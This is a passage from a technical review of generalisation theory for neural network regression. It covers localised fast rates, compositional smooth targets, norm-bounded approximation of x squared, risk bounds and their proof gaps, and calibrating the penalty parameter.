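- If we localise, we use the fact that a function can beat $g^*$ on the data only if the fluctuation makes up for its error. This requires $r\le4B\sqrt{rH/n}$, and hence $r\le16B^2H/n$, the fast rate.

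With $B=1$ and $H/n=0.0001$, the first bound is 0.08 and the second is 0.0016. Since $r$ isn't known beforehand, the proof applies the argument at radii $r_0,2r_0,4r_0,\dots$ and adds up the failure probabilities.

Subtracting an offset, as Liang and colleagues do, gives the same result without choosing a radius. We subtract $e(g)$ from twice the gap between a function's risk and its average loss on the data, then take the largest value of this difference instead of the largest gap. The largest value of $8B\sqrt{e(g)H/n}-e(g)$ is again $16B^2H/n$. The drawback, in the review's version, is a factor of 2 on the approximation error.

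Bounded functions are essential to this argument because the variance has to shrink with the error. The bound on the responses is easier to relax. For example, Deng and colleagues allow normal noise as long as the functions are bounded.

Even with localisation, the error may fall more slowly than $1/n$, because $H$ depends on how finely we have to cover the class. To resolve squared errors of size $\varepsilon^2$, we need a cover of radius about $\varepsilon$, so the squared error is roughly the $\varepsilon^2$ that satisfies $H(\varepsilon)=n\varepsilon^2$. The table below solves this equation for three classes, ignoring constants. A function is $\beta$-smooth if, roughly, its derivatives up to order $\beta$ are bounded.

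| Class | Entropy $H(\varepsilon)$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed architecture with $D$ free parameters | $D\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $D\log(n)/n$ |
| Entry-sum ball with very many weights | $\log(P)/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt{\log(P)/n}$ |
| $\beta$-smooth functions of $d$ inputs | $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ | $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ |

In the second row, localisation does not improve the rate in $n$, because the entropy grows too quickly at small radii to allow anything faster than the slow rate. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) reports the same split between slow and fast rates in reinforcement learning. Its residual falls like $n^{-1/4}$ ($1/\sqrt n$ after squaring) for norm-bounded networks of any width, and at the faster localised rate for networks of fixed architecture.

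The rate in the third row is faster than $1/\sqrt n$ when $\beta > d/2$ and slower when $\beta < d/2$. For smooth targets, the network also has to grow with the sample to keep the approximation error down, which offsets part of the gain from localisation. With $\beta=2$ and four inputs, the review's slow analysis gives $n^{-1/3}$ and its fast analysis gives only $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the guaranteed error then takes eight times the data under the slow analysis and four times under the fast one.

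### Sparse networks and compositional targets

With 100 inputs and $\beta=2$, the exponent in the third row is $4/104$, so halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data. No estimator can avoid this for general smooth functions. Schmidt-Hieber (2017) showed in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* that networks can do far better if the target is built from simpler parts.

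Schmidt-Hieber assumes that $g^*$ is a composition $h_q\circ\dots\circ h_0$, where each component of $h_i$ depends on at most $t_i$ variables and is $\beta_i$-smooth. If a later function is rough, it reduces the smoothness of what comes before it, so the relevant quantity is

$$\beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{j>i}\min\{\beta_j,1\} .$$

The rate is that of the hardest part:

$$\varphi_n=\max_i\,n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)} .$$

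The input dimension $d$ no longer appears in the exponent. For an additive function $g^*(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$ with 2-smooth terms, the rate is $\varphi_n=n^{-4/5}$ for any number of inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data, instead of 67 million times as much.

The theorem bounds the squared error at new inputs by a constant times $\varphi_n\log^3n$. It assumes normal noise and inputs in the unit cube, and it places these conditions on the network:

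- every weight and shift is at most 1 in absolute value;
- the outputs stay below a bound $F$ that is at least as large as the target;
- the depth is of order $\log n$, and every hidden layer has at least about $n\varphi_n$ units;
- about $n\varphi_n\log n$ of the weights and shifts are nonzero;
- the fit comes close to the smallest squared error within this class.

If the last condition fails, the error is of the same order as the shortfall in the fit. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no estimator can achieve a faster rate than $\varphi_n$ for these targets, provided that the later functions don't involve more variables than the earlier stages supply. Estimators that expand the function in a wavelet basis do much worse for targets of the form $f(x_1+\dots+x_d)$ with $f$ at most 1-smooth, because the exponent in their rate still depends on $d$.

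The logarithmic factor is large at practical sample sizes. In the additive example with $n=10{,}000$, $n^{-4/5}$ is 0.0006 but $\log^3n$ is 781, so the bound is about 0.49 before multiplying by its unspecified constant. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithmic factor is probably an artefact of the proof.

Golestaneh and colleagues object that results of this kind reach $1/n$ only under "very strict assumptions", citing the bounds on the weights and on the network functions. These bounds seem to me less serious than the restriction on the number of nonzero weights. Their own class also bounds every weight, through the entry-sum norms, and an output bound requires only a rough idea of how large the target can be. The number of nonzero weights, however, has to suit the smoothness of the unknown target, and, as Taheri and colleagues pointed out, searching over the positions of these weights is infeasible.

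Sparsity also explains why the two theories give different rates. Schmidt-Hieber's estimation error is of order $s/n$ for a network with $s$ nonzero weights, ignoring depth and logarithmic factors. The hard functions of Golestaneh and colleagues use about $V\sqrt n/\sigma$ coordinates, so a network needs at least that many nonzero weights to represent them. Substituting this number for $s$ gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ again. The rate is $1/n$ only if the number of nonzero weights stays fixed as the sample grows.

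Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer later removed the sparsity constraint. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) cites their 2021 result, which covers smooth compositional targets at nearly the same rates up to logarithms. Schmidt-Hieber thought it conceivable that a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero weights would instead find the right sparsity automatically, but left the more practical $\ell_1$ penalty and weight decay to future work.

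### Rates for two shallow networks with weight decay

For two simple kinds of network, we can compare these worst-case rates with a prediction of how fast the error of penalised least squares actually falls. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) study both kinds, with weight decay and standard normal inputs, in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*.

A diagonal network multiplies each input coordinate by two weights in succession and adds up the results. It can represent only linear functions, but weight decay on the two factors is equivalent to the lasso penalty on their product. A quadratic network squares the output of each hidden unit. Fitting it is equivalent to estimating a $d\times d$ matrix with a penalty on the sum of its singular values. The diagonal network has $d$ coefficients to estimate and the quadratic network has $d^2$, so the effective sample size $N$ is $n$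 for the diagonal network and $n/d$ for the quadratic one.

The targets have a power-law spectrum: the $i$-th largest coefficient, or eigenvalue of the matrix, is of order $i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>1/2$. A large $\gamma$ means that a few components carry most of the signal. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the squared error at new inputs falls like

$$N^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}\quad\text{for }N\text{ well below }d^{2\gamma},\qquad\text{and like }\;\frac dN\quad\text{beyond that.}$$

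Without noise, the prediction error falls like $N^{1-2\gamma}$ while $N$ is well below $d$, and it reaches zero beyond that. The rates for the diagonal network hold up to logarithmic factors.

| $\gamma$ | Rate with noise | Data needed to halve the error | Rate without noise | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $N^{-1/3}$ | × 8 | $N^{-1/2}$ | × 4 |
| 1 | $N^{-1/2}$ | × 4 | $N^{-1}$ | × 2 |
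| 2 | $N^{-3/4}$ | × 2.5 | $N^{-3}$ | × 1.3 |

With noise, the error falls as $1/\sqrt N$ only when $\gamma=1$. This case is also the closest to an entry-sum constraint, since the sum of coefficients of size $1/i$ grows only logarithmically with $d$. For $\gamma=1$, the rate changes to $d/N$ at $N\approx d^2$. In the diagonal network this corresponds to $d\approx\sqrt n$, the same boundary as in the lower bound of Golestaneh and colleagues.

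The penalty also affects the shape of the learning curve. If $\lambda$ is too small, the error falls at first, rises as $N$ approaches $d$ because the network begins to fit the noise, and then falls again. No single exponent describes this curve, so a fitted exponent would depend on the range of $N$ used.

Defilippis and colleagues derive these rates from equations that others have proved only for a fixed ratio of $N$ to $d$, and they conjecture that the equations hold more widely. Their simulations, with $d$ from 100 to 800 and three strengths of the penalty, agree closely with the predictions. The simulated data came from the model itself, so the exponents do not directly describe how fast the error falls on MNIST or house-price data.

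The results show that the size of $\lambda$ is a poor guide to how fast the error falls. When there is noise, the best $\lambda$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for every $\gamma$ over most of the range before the change to $d/N$, just as the effective noise does. A bound of the form $2\lambda\kappa$ with fixed $\kappa$ therefore falls like $1/\sqrt n$ whether the actual error falls like $N^{-1/3}$ or $N^{-3/4}$.

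## Adding the approximation error and carrying the bound to new inputs

A bound of the form $2\lambda\kappa$ with a fixed $\kappa$ assumes that some network matches the data-generating function $g^*$ at the observed inputs. Few real data-generating functions are networks, and the oracle inequality still applies when $g^*$ is not one, but networks closer to $g^*$ usually have larger norms.

For example, let $g^*(x)=x^2$ with inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$, a second input coordinate that always equals 1, and normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. A network with one hidden layer of $N$ units can join the points of the curve at $0,1/N,\dots,1$ with straight lines. Its approximation error is $1/(30N^4)$. If we rescale the units to minimise the entry-sum norm product $\pi$, it is roughly $3N$ for large $N$. The table shows the sum of the approximation error and $2\lambda\pi$, with $\lambda$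 from peeling inside an exponential and a failure probability of 5 per cent.

| Hidden units | Approximation error | Norm product | Bound, $n$ = 10,000 | Bound, $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 3.7 | 0.050 | 0.0068 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 9.6 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.000008 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.027 |

Always predicting zero has an error of 0.2, so the eight-unit competitor gives a vacuous bound at 10,000 observations, even though it matches the target almost perfectly. With a million observations, the best of these competitors has two units instead of one. The best $N$ grows like $\lambda^{-1/5}$, and the resulting bound falls like $n^{-2/5}$, more slowly than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. The row-sum norm avoids this slower rate because the product of the row-sum norms stays below 4 for every $N$.

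Taheri and colleagues expect a reasonably small $\kappa$ to suffice, especially for wide and deep networks, and cite a 2017 approximation theorem by Dmitry Yarotsky. That theorem bounds the number of weights and layers but not the norms, and the norm of its main building block grows exponentially.

### Approximating a square with a sawtooth

Yarotsky's building block approximates $x^2$ by adding layers instead of units. Let $T_1$ be the tent function from the discussion of depth, and let $T_i$ apply it $i$ times. The approximation is

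$$f_m(x)=x-\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{T_i(x)}{4^i} .$$

As *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* explains, $f_m$ equals $x^2$ at every multiple of $2^{-m}$ and is linear in between. If a line meets the curve at two points whose $x$-values differ by $h$, it is within $h^2/4$ of the curve between them, so the error of $f_m$ is at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. A network with about $m$ hidden layers of at most five units each can compute $f_m$. A single hidden layer would need $2^m$ units to produce the same function.

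The usual formula for the tent is

$$T_1(x)=2\max\{0,x\}-4\max\{0,x-\tfrac12\}+2\max\{0,x-1\} .$$

The tent's incoming weights $(1,1,1)$ have operator norm $\sqrt3$ and its outgoing weights $(2,-4,2)$ have operator norm $\sqrt{24}$, so their product is $6\sqrt2\approx8.5$. For $m$ composed tents, the product is $(6\sqrt2)^m$. Each further composition divides the error by 4 and multiplies the norm product by about 8.5. After ten compositions, the error is at most $2.4\times10^{-7}$ and the norm product is about $1.9\times10^9$. With the entry-sum norm, each composition multiplies the product by 24.

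The norms grow because the network enlarges the signal in every layer and shrinks it again at the end. The target $x^2$ does not require such norms, since its slope on $[0,1]$ is at most 2 and the version of $f_m$ with a single hidden layer has a product of operator norms below 2.

### A norm product that accounts for inactive units

Jiaxin Shi, Ziyuan Chen, Jian Huang and Hansheng Wang remove this growth in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*. They replace the tents by $Z_i=T_i/2^i$, whose slopes are all 1 or $-1$. Then $f_m(x)=x-\sum_iZ_i(x)/2^i$, and their recursion for $Z_i$ simplifies to

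$$Z_{i+1}(x)=2^{-(i+1)}-\big|Z_i(x)-2^{-(i+1)}\big| .$$

Each layer folds the previous function over at half its height. The weights stay at 1 and $-1$, and only the shifts change from layer to layer.

The product of the layers' operator norms still overstates the slope of a fold. A ReLU network computes $|t|$ as $\max\{0,t\}+\max\{0,-t\}$. The incoming weights $(1,-1)$ and the outgoing weights $(1,1)$ each have operator norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, although the slope of $|t|$ never exceeds 1. After $m$ folds the product is $2^m$. Limiting every layer's operator norm to 1 does not help, because a ReLU network under that limit cannot represent $|t|$.

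The two units in a fold are never active together, so at any input the signal passes through only one of them. The split spectral norm product $\rho$ takes this into account. Call two units opposite if the incoming weights and shift of one are exactly the negatives of the other's. Let $\mathcal I_l$ contain every set of units in layer $l$ that has no opposite pair, with all inputs forming one set and the output another. Then

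$$\rho(g)=\prod_{l=0}^{L}\;\max_{I\in\mathcal I_{l+1},\;J\in\mathcal I_l}\big\|W^l_{I,J}\big\| ,$$

where $W^l_{I,J}$ keeps only the rows in $I$ and the columns in $J$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the operator norm. In a chain of folds, each such submatrix is a single entry of size 1, so $\rho=1$ for every $m$. Shi and colleagues prove that the slope of a network never exceeds $\rho$. They also show that $D$ hidden layers of at most three units approximate $x^2$ to within $2^{-D}$ with $\rho\le\sqrt{2e}\approx2.33$, only slightly more than the slope of $x^2$ itself.

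However, the two units have to match exactly. If we double the incoming weights of one unit in a fold and halve its outgoing weight, the function stays the same but $\rho$ rises from 1 to 2.5. The value of $\rho$ therefore depends on which weights represent the function.

### Smooth targets with a bounded norm

The main approximation theorem of Shi and colleagues covers functions on the unit cube with smoothness $s>d/2+1$. For each such function and every $D$, some ReLU network with depth of order $D\log D$ approximates the function to within a constant times $D^{-s/d}$ everywhere on the cube. Neither the width nor the bound on $\rho$ grows with $D$.

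The construction, like most of its kind, divides the cube into $K^d$ cells, with $K\approx D^{1/d}$. It approximates the function near each grid point by a Taylor polynomial and blends the polynomials with bump functions. Each bump falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of $1/K$, so its slope is of order $K$, and the network has to add about $K^d$ blended terms. A network that computes the bumps separately therefore has a norm that grows with $K$.

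Shi and colleagues instead approximate each bump and its Taylor term as one product. Where the bump is nonzero, a Taylor term of order $r$ is at most about $K^{-r}$. This reduces the norm bound to order $K^{d+1-r}$, which does not grow with $K$ if $r\ge d+1$.

The function values are terms of order zero, so no small factor multiplies them. To approximate them, the network starts with a coarse interpolation and adds corrections on finer and finer grids. With one input and grid spacing $h$, the correction at a midpoint is the function's value there minus the average of its values at the two neighbouring grid points, which is of order $h^2$ for a function with two bounded derivatives. For $x^2$ the correction is exactly $-h^2/4$, and the corrections are the terms of the sawtooth series. Terms of orders 1 to $d$ need both techniques combined.

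The norm bound is constant in $D$ but can be enormous. For the terms of orders 1 to $d$, the stated constant is $24e^{7/4}\approx138$ with one input, but it has more than a hundred billion digits with two. Much smaller norms may well suffice, but the theorem as stated is useful only for the rate. It also requires a very smooth target, with at least 51 bounded derivatives for the 100 inputs of the running example.

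For less smooth functions, the known constructions need norms that grow with the width. Shi and colleagues cite results by Yang and Zhou for one hidden layer of $w$ units. If $s<(d+3)/2$, the error is of order $w^{-s/d}$ with a norm of order $w^{(d+3-2s)/(2d)}$. With three inputs and $s=1$, halving the error takes eight times the width and four times the norm. If $s>(d+3)/2$, the norm can stay fixed, but the error bound is then $w^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$ however smooth the function is, a limit that the deep construction doesn't have.

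### Balancing the two errors

To see how the input dimension affects the rate, ignore constants and logarithms and suppose that a network spends a fixed number of weights on each of $K^d$ cells. It then has $P\approx K^d$ weights and a worst error of $K^{-s}$, or $P^{-2s/d}$ after squaring. With localisation, the estimation error is about $P/n$. The total is

$$P^{-2s/d}+\frac Pn .$$

The two terms are equal at $P=n^{d/(2s+d)}$, where both are $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. The rate depends on the dimension $d$ because halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by $2^d$. Halving the error takes $2^{1+d/(2s)}$ times as much data, and this factor doubles with every $2s$ additional input variables.

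With a norm penalty and no limit on the width, the estimation error is $\pi/\sqrt n$ instead of $P/n$. For $s<(d+3)/2$, inserting the norm from Yang and Zhou's result gives a rate of $n^{-2s/(2s+d+3)}$, as if the target had three more inputs. For smoother targets the rate is $n^{-1/2}$.

### A penalised estimator with a bounded slope

Shi and colleagues fit their networks by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-g(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\rho(g)$$

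over all ReLU networks of a given width and depth, including shifts. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution on the unit cube, that the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant variance given the inputs, and that $g^*$ has smoothness $s>d/2+1$. They also assume that the exact minimiser is available. The width is fixed, and the depth is of order $D_n\log D_n$ with $D_n=(n/\log^2n)^{d/(2s+d)}$. For a suitable $\lambda$, the expected squared error at a new input is then at most

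$$C\,n^{-2s/(2s+d)}\big(\log(en)\big)^{4s/(2s+d)} .$$

This is the rate from the balance above, up to the logarithmic factor, and no estimator can improve on its power of $n$ for such targets. For the fitted network, the expected value of $\rho$ and the expected slope also stay bounded as $n$ grows. An analyst needs to know $s$ to choose the depth and $\lambda$, and the paper leaves a data-driven choice to future work.

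The penalty here keeps the slope from growing, whereas in the oracle inequality of Taheri and colleagues it cancels the noise term. The required $\lambda$ is of the same order as the error bound. Because $s>d/2+1$, it falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$ and eventually drops below the effective noise, so the penalty alone cannot cancel the noise term. The small number of weights controls the noise instead. The entropy bound is proportional to the depth, up to a logarithm, and the norm appears only inside that logarithm. The theorem therefore does not support networks with more weights than observations.

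Shi and colleagues ran simulations with three target functions of one or two inputs: a repeated composition, a product of cosines and a sum of sines. For each target, they used four noise levels and samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. The networks had two to ten hidden layers of eight units. They trained them with Adam, a standard gradient method, on 80 per cent of the data and used the rest to choose the depth and $\lambda$. Over 100 repetitions, they compared these networks with the same networks fitted without a penalty. They measured the squared error at new inputs and the sensitivity, which is the largest change in output per unit change in input over a fine grid. The table shows the results for 500 observations at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.4.

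| Target | Inputs | Error, no penalty | Error, penalty | Sensitivity, no penalty | Sensitivity, penalty | Sensitivity of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 1 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Composition | 2 | 0.0412 | 0.0344 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Product | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0058 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Product | 2 | 0.0540 | 0.0461 | 31.7 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.0055 | 0.0045 | 13.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
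| Sum | 2 | 0.0124 | 0.0091 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

At this sample size, the penalty lowered the sensitivity in all 24 settings, by 31 to 75 per cent. Which method was more accurate depended on the number of inputs, although the authors call their accuracy comparable. With two inputs, the penalised networks were more accurate in all 12 settings, by up to 26 per cent, but with one input they were less accurate in 10 of 12, by up to 28 per cent.

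These results are good evidence that penalising a norm product makes fitted networks less sensitive, but weaker evidence about the split version of the product. Networks trained from random starting weights almost never contain exactly opposite units, and without such pairs $\rho$ is the ordinary product of operator norms. The simulations therefore tested the ordinary product, unless the architecture contained opposite pairs by design.

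### Risk bounds for new inputs

The theorem of Shi and colleagues already applies to new inputs, but the oracle inequality of Taheri and colleagues applies only to the observed ones. To extend that inequality to new inputs, we need to assume that the observed inputs are random and that new inputs come from the same distribution.

Taheri and colleagues do this for a target that equals a network $\kappa_*g_{\Omega_*}$. Write $A=\kappa_*(2/L)^L\sqrt L$. For ReLU networks and $n$ large enough, they state that with probability at least $1-1/n$

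$$\mathrm{risk}(\hat g)\le1.01\,\mathrm{risk}(\kappa_*g_{\Omega_*})+a\,\frac{\sqrt{\log(2P)}\,\log(2n)}{\sqrt n}\left(A\,\|x\|_n+A^2\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^4}\,\right) .$$

The term with $A$ is the bound on the prediction error. The term with $A^2$ accounts for carrying the bound to new inputs, and it can be far larger. In the running example with norm product 1 and inputs of length 10, it is about 900,000 times the term with $A$, largely because the depth factor is loose.

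The lemma's proof also uses two assumptions that the lemma does not state. The lemma assumes independent inputs, but the proof replaces an expectation at a new input with an average of expectations at the observed inputs, which requires the inputs to be identically distributed. The lemma keeps the earlier condition that the target agrees with the network at the observed inputs, but the proof also uses this agreement at new inputs.

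The factor 1.01 adds 1 per cent of the noise variance to the bound, however large the sample. Splitting the risk exactly into the noise variance and the expected squared distance from $g^*$ would avoid this.

Lederer gives a similar bound for the estimator that penalises the last layer. He assumes that the inputs are independent and identically distributed, that $g^*$ is a network in the class with last matrix $W^L_*$, and that $\lambda$ equals the effective noise and tends to zero. For any $\varepsilon>0$, with one output, the claim is that with probability at least $1-1/n$

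$$\mathrm{risk}(\hat g)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{risk}(g^*)+c\,\|x\|_{n,\infty}\sqrt{\frac{L\big(\log(2nP)\big)^3}{n}}\;\|W^L_*\|_1 ,$$

where $c$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the noise. The bound has no term with the square of the norm, and without one it cannot hold in general. Let the first input coordinate always equal 1, and let the second equal 1 with probability $1/n^2$ and 0 otherwise. Let the target be $M$ times the second coordinate. With probability at least $1-1/n$, the second coordinate is zero throughout the sample. The responses are then pure noise, and with $\lambda$ equal to the effective noise the fitted network is zero everywhere. Its risk exceeds the noise variance by $M^2/n^2$. For $M=n^2$ this excess is $n^2$, but the stated bound grows only like $n^{3/2}$, up to logarithms.

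### A gap in the contraction step

The proof by Taheri and colleagues has to show that the average of $(\hat\kappa g_\Omega(x_i)-g^*(x_i))^2$ over the data is close to its expectation for every $\Omega$ in the unit ball. They first use symmetrisation, which compares the sample with an independent second sample from the same distribution. Swapping an observation with its counterpart does not change the joint distribution, so we can attach a random sign $\epsilon_i$ to each term. It then remains to bound

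$$\sup_{h(\Omega)\le1}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\big(\hat\kappa g_\Omega(x_i)-g^*(x_i)\big)^2\right| .$$

The proof writes each square as $\alpha_i\big(2\hat\kappa^2g_\Omega(x_i)^2+2g^*(x_i)^2\big)$, with a multiplier $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and then uses the contraction principle to remove the multipliers. The cited version of that principle applies to fixed multipliers, but here $\alpha_i$ depends on $g_\Omega(x_i)$, so it changes from one network to another.

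This step can fail badly for a general class of functions. Suppose that $g^*=1$ at every input and that the fitted functions can take any pattern of values 1 and $-1$. The sum $2g^2+2g^{*2}$ is then always 4, and without the multipliers its signed average is $\frac4n\left|\sum_i\epsilon_i\right|$, about 0.03 for $n=10{,}000$. The squares $(g-g^*)^2$ are 0 where $g=1$ and 4 where $g=-1$, so choosing $g=-1$ exactly where the sign is positive gives them a signed average of about 2.

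The conclusion for ReLU networks can still be recovered at the same rate. Expanding the square gives three terms, and only the cross term, $-2\hat\kappa g_\Omega(x_i)g^*(x_i)$, needs a new argument. By homogeneity, $|g^*(x_i)|\,g_\Omega(x_i)=g_\Omega\big(|g^*(x_i)|\,x_i\big)$. The cross term is therefore an effective noise with random signs and rescaled inputs, and the covering argument bounds it by a term of the same order as the one with $A^2$.

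The proof also treats the fitted scale $\hat\kappa$ as a fixed number, although it depends on the data. Taking the supremum over all scales up to $3\kappa_*$ fixes this, because doubling the tuning parameter keeps $\hat\kappa$ below that limit.

### The standard argument for bounded networks

The argument is simpler if we know a number $B$ with $|g^*|\le B$. We clip the fitted network's outputs to the interval from $-B$ to $B$, which never moves them farther from $g^*$. The differences $g-g^*$ then lie between $-2B$ and $2B$, where the squaring function has slope at most $4B$ in absolute value.

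*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* states the contraction principle in the form we need. Applying one fixed function with slope at most $4B$ and value zero at zero to every member of a class raises its Rademacher complexity by a factor of at most $4B$. Squaring is the same function for every network, so the problem with varying multipliers does not arise. Let the supremum run over clipped networks with norm product at most $3\pi$, where $\pi$ belongs to the target. Symmetrisation contributes a factor of 2, and hence

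$$\mathbb E\sup_g\Big\{\mathbb E\big(g(x)-g^*(x)\big)^2-\mathrm{err}(g)\Big\}\;\le\;8B\;\mathbb E\sup_g\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,g(x_i) .$$

The target has disappeared from the right-hand side because it is the same for all networks and the signs average zero. Clipping also has slope at most 1, so a further contraction removes it. If the input coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, peeling inside an exponential shows that the right-hand side is at most

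$$24B\pi\sqrt{\frac{2\big(L\log2+\log(2d)\big)}{n}} .$$

Moving from observed to new inputs adds this amount to the bound. For the running example with $B=\pi=1$, it is 1.19 at 10,000 observations and 0.12 at a million. Always predicting zero has an error of at most 1, so the bound for new inputs is vacuous at 10,000 observations. The bound holds on average, and McDiarmid's inequality turns it into a high-probability bound by adding a term of order $B^2/\sqrt n$.

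### Inputs from a different distribution

Symmetrisation works only if the observed and new inputs have the same distribution, so none of these risk bounds covers a shifted distribution. For example, the four-unit approximation of $x^2$ has an error of at most $1/64$ on $[0,1]$. Beyond 1 it continues as a straight line, and at $x=2$ it equals 2.75 instead of 4, an error that cannot be detected from data on $[0,1]$.

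If the density of the new inputs is at most $w$ times the density of the old ones, the expected squared distance from $g^*$ grows by a factor of at most $w$. Without a condition like this, a small error under the old distribution does not limit the error under the new one.

A bound on the fitted network's slope helps if the inputs move only a short distance. Shi and colleagues let an adversary move each new input by up to $\eta$ within the unit cube, and they compare the prediction at the moved input with the target at the original input. The expected worst-case squared error is at most a constant times $r_n+\eta^2$, where $r_n$ is the error rate without perturbations. Since the target also has a bounded slope, the same order holds if we compare with the target at the moved input. The result therefore covers a new population formed by moving each input in the old one by at most $\eta$.

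A similar result holds for inputs that an earlier model has estimated with mean squared error $\delta^2$, both in the training data and at prediction time. If the tuning parameter is of order $r_n+\delta^2$, so is the squared error.

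## Setting the tuning parameter and training the network

The oracle inequality assumes that the tuning parameter $\lambda$ exceeds a quantile of the effective noise and that the fitted network globally minimises the penalised criterion. An analyst can't observe this quantile, and no known method reliably finds the global minimum for a general deep network. Researchers have partly solved both problems, mostly for linear regression, networks with one hidden layer, or extremely wide networks.

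### Choosing λ on held-out data

Taheri and colleagues leave a constant unspecified in their threshold for $\lambda$, so it cannot be computed. Peeling inside an exponential gives a computable threshold, but only when the noise is symmetric and $\sigma$ is known. This threshold is an upper bound on the quantile and may be well above it.

People usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, fit the network on all parts but one, and measure its error on the part left out. After doing this for every part, they pick the $\lambda$ with the smallest average error and refit on all the data. This procedure doesn't ensure that the chosen $\lambda$ exceeds the effective noise. Lederer and Vogt say that finite-sample guarantees for practical calibration are scarce even for the lasso. One exception they cite is a 2016 result on cross-validation by Chetverikov and colleagues.

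A single split has a simple guarantee of its own. Suppose we fit $K$ networks with different values of $\lambda$ on one part of the data, and let $\hat g$ be the one with the smallest squared error on $m$ held-out observations. Let $g^\circ$ be the candidate with the smallest prediction error at the held-out inputs. Comparing their held-out errors gives

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)-\mathrm{err}(g^\circ)\le\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\big(\hat g(x_i)-g^\circ(x_i)\big) .$$

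The held-out noise is independent of all $K$ candidates. For each candidate, the right-hand side is therefore sub-Gaussian, with typical size $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ times the candidate's root-mean-square distance from $g^\circ$. That distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{err}(\hat g)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{err}(g^\circ)}$ for the chosen network, and dividing by this sum shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

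$$\sqrt{\mathrm{err}(\hat g)}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{err}(g^\circ)}+2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}} .$$

With 20 candidates, 2,000 held-out observations, $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.15. The guarantee holds however the candidates were trained, but it is only relative to the other candidates, so if all of them are poor, the chosen one is too. It no longer applies once we refit the network on all the data.

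### Estimating the effective noise

For the lasso, Lederer and Vogt estimate the quantile $\lambda_t$ itself, using a bootstrap:

1. For each $\lambda$ on a grid, fit the lasso and compute the residuals $r_i$.
2. Draw standard normal multipliers $e_1,\dots,e_n$ many times, and for each draw compute $\max_j\left|\frac2n\sum_i x_{ij}r_ie_i\right|$.
3. Let $q(\lambda)$ be the level that these maxima exceed with frequency $t$.
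4. Start at the largest $\lambda$ and move down the grid for as long as $q(\lambda)\le\lambda$. The last value reached is the estimate.

If $\lambda$ is too large, the fit is too close to zero and the residuals still contain part of the signal, so $q(\lambda)$ overestimates the quantile. But the excess grows at most like $\sqrt\lambda$, so $q(\lambda)$ stays below $\lambda$ until $\lambda$ decreases to about $\lambda_t$. At that point the lasso fits well, the residuals resemble the noise, and $q(\lambda)$ is close to $\lambda$.

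The method can be used without knowing the noise distribution or its variance. The theory assumes independent observations, bounded inputs, noise with slightly more than four finite moments, and a number of coefficients that grows no faster than a power of $n$. It also requires $\|\beta^*\|_1$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Under these conditions, the lasso has almost the same error bound with the estimated $\lambda$ as with the true quantile, and the additional failure probability falls like a power of $1/n$.

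For a network, the maximum over coordinates becomes a supremum over a ball of weights, which the proof does not cover. A small simulation shows what this supremum involves:

1. Draw 500 inputs with two coordinates, uniform between $-1$ and 1, and keep them fixed.
2. Draw 500 standard normal noise values.
3. Find the largest absolute noise average, $z_1$, over networks with one hidden layer and norm product at most 1.
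4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and take the 95th percentile of $z_1$.

The third step is the difficult one. By the argument that removed the width, a single hidden unit attains the supremum, so we have to maximise

$$\left|\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\max\{0,w^\top x_i\}\right|\quad\text{over}\quad\|w\|_1\le1 .$$

The sum is linear in $w$ until some $w^\top x_i$ changes sign, and $\|w\|_1$ is linear until a coordinate of $w$ changes sign. The maximum therefore lies at a $w$ where $d-1$ of these $n+d$ quantities are zero. With two inputs, this leaves 1,004 candidates, which a computer can check almost instantly. The 95th percentile should fall between about 0.09, the value from the four corners of the ball alone, and 0.16, the peeling threshold. The scale form of the estimator uses the result divided by 4.

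In general there are $2\binom{n+d}{d-1}$ candidates. At 500 observations that is about 250,000 for three inputs and 5 billion for five, so checking them all is infeasible for the 100 inputs of the running example. Gradient ascent from many random starts is faster, but it can stop at a local maximum. It then underestimates the effective noise, which can make $\lambda$ too small for the guarantee to hold. Running it on the two-input problem first would show how large the underestimate tends to be. A bootstrap for networks would need one such maximisation for every $\lambda$ on the grid and every draw of the multipliers.

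### Stopping early instead of penalising

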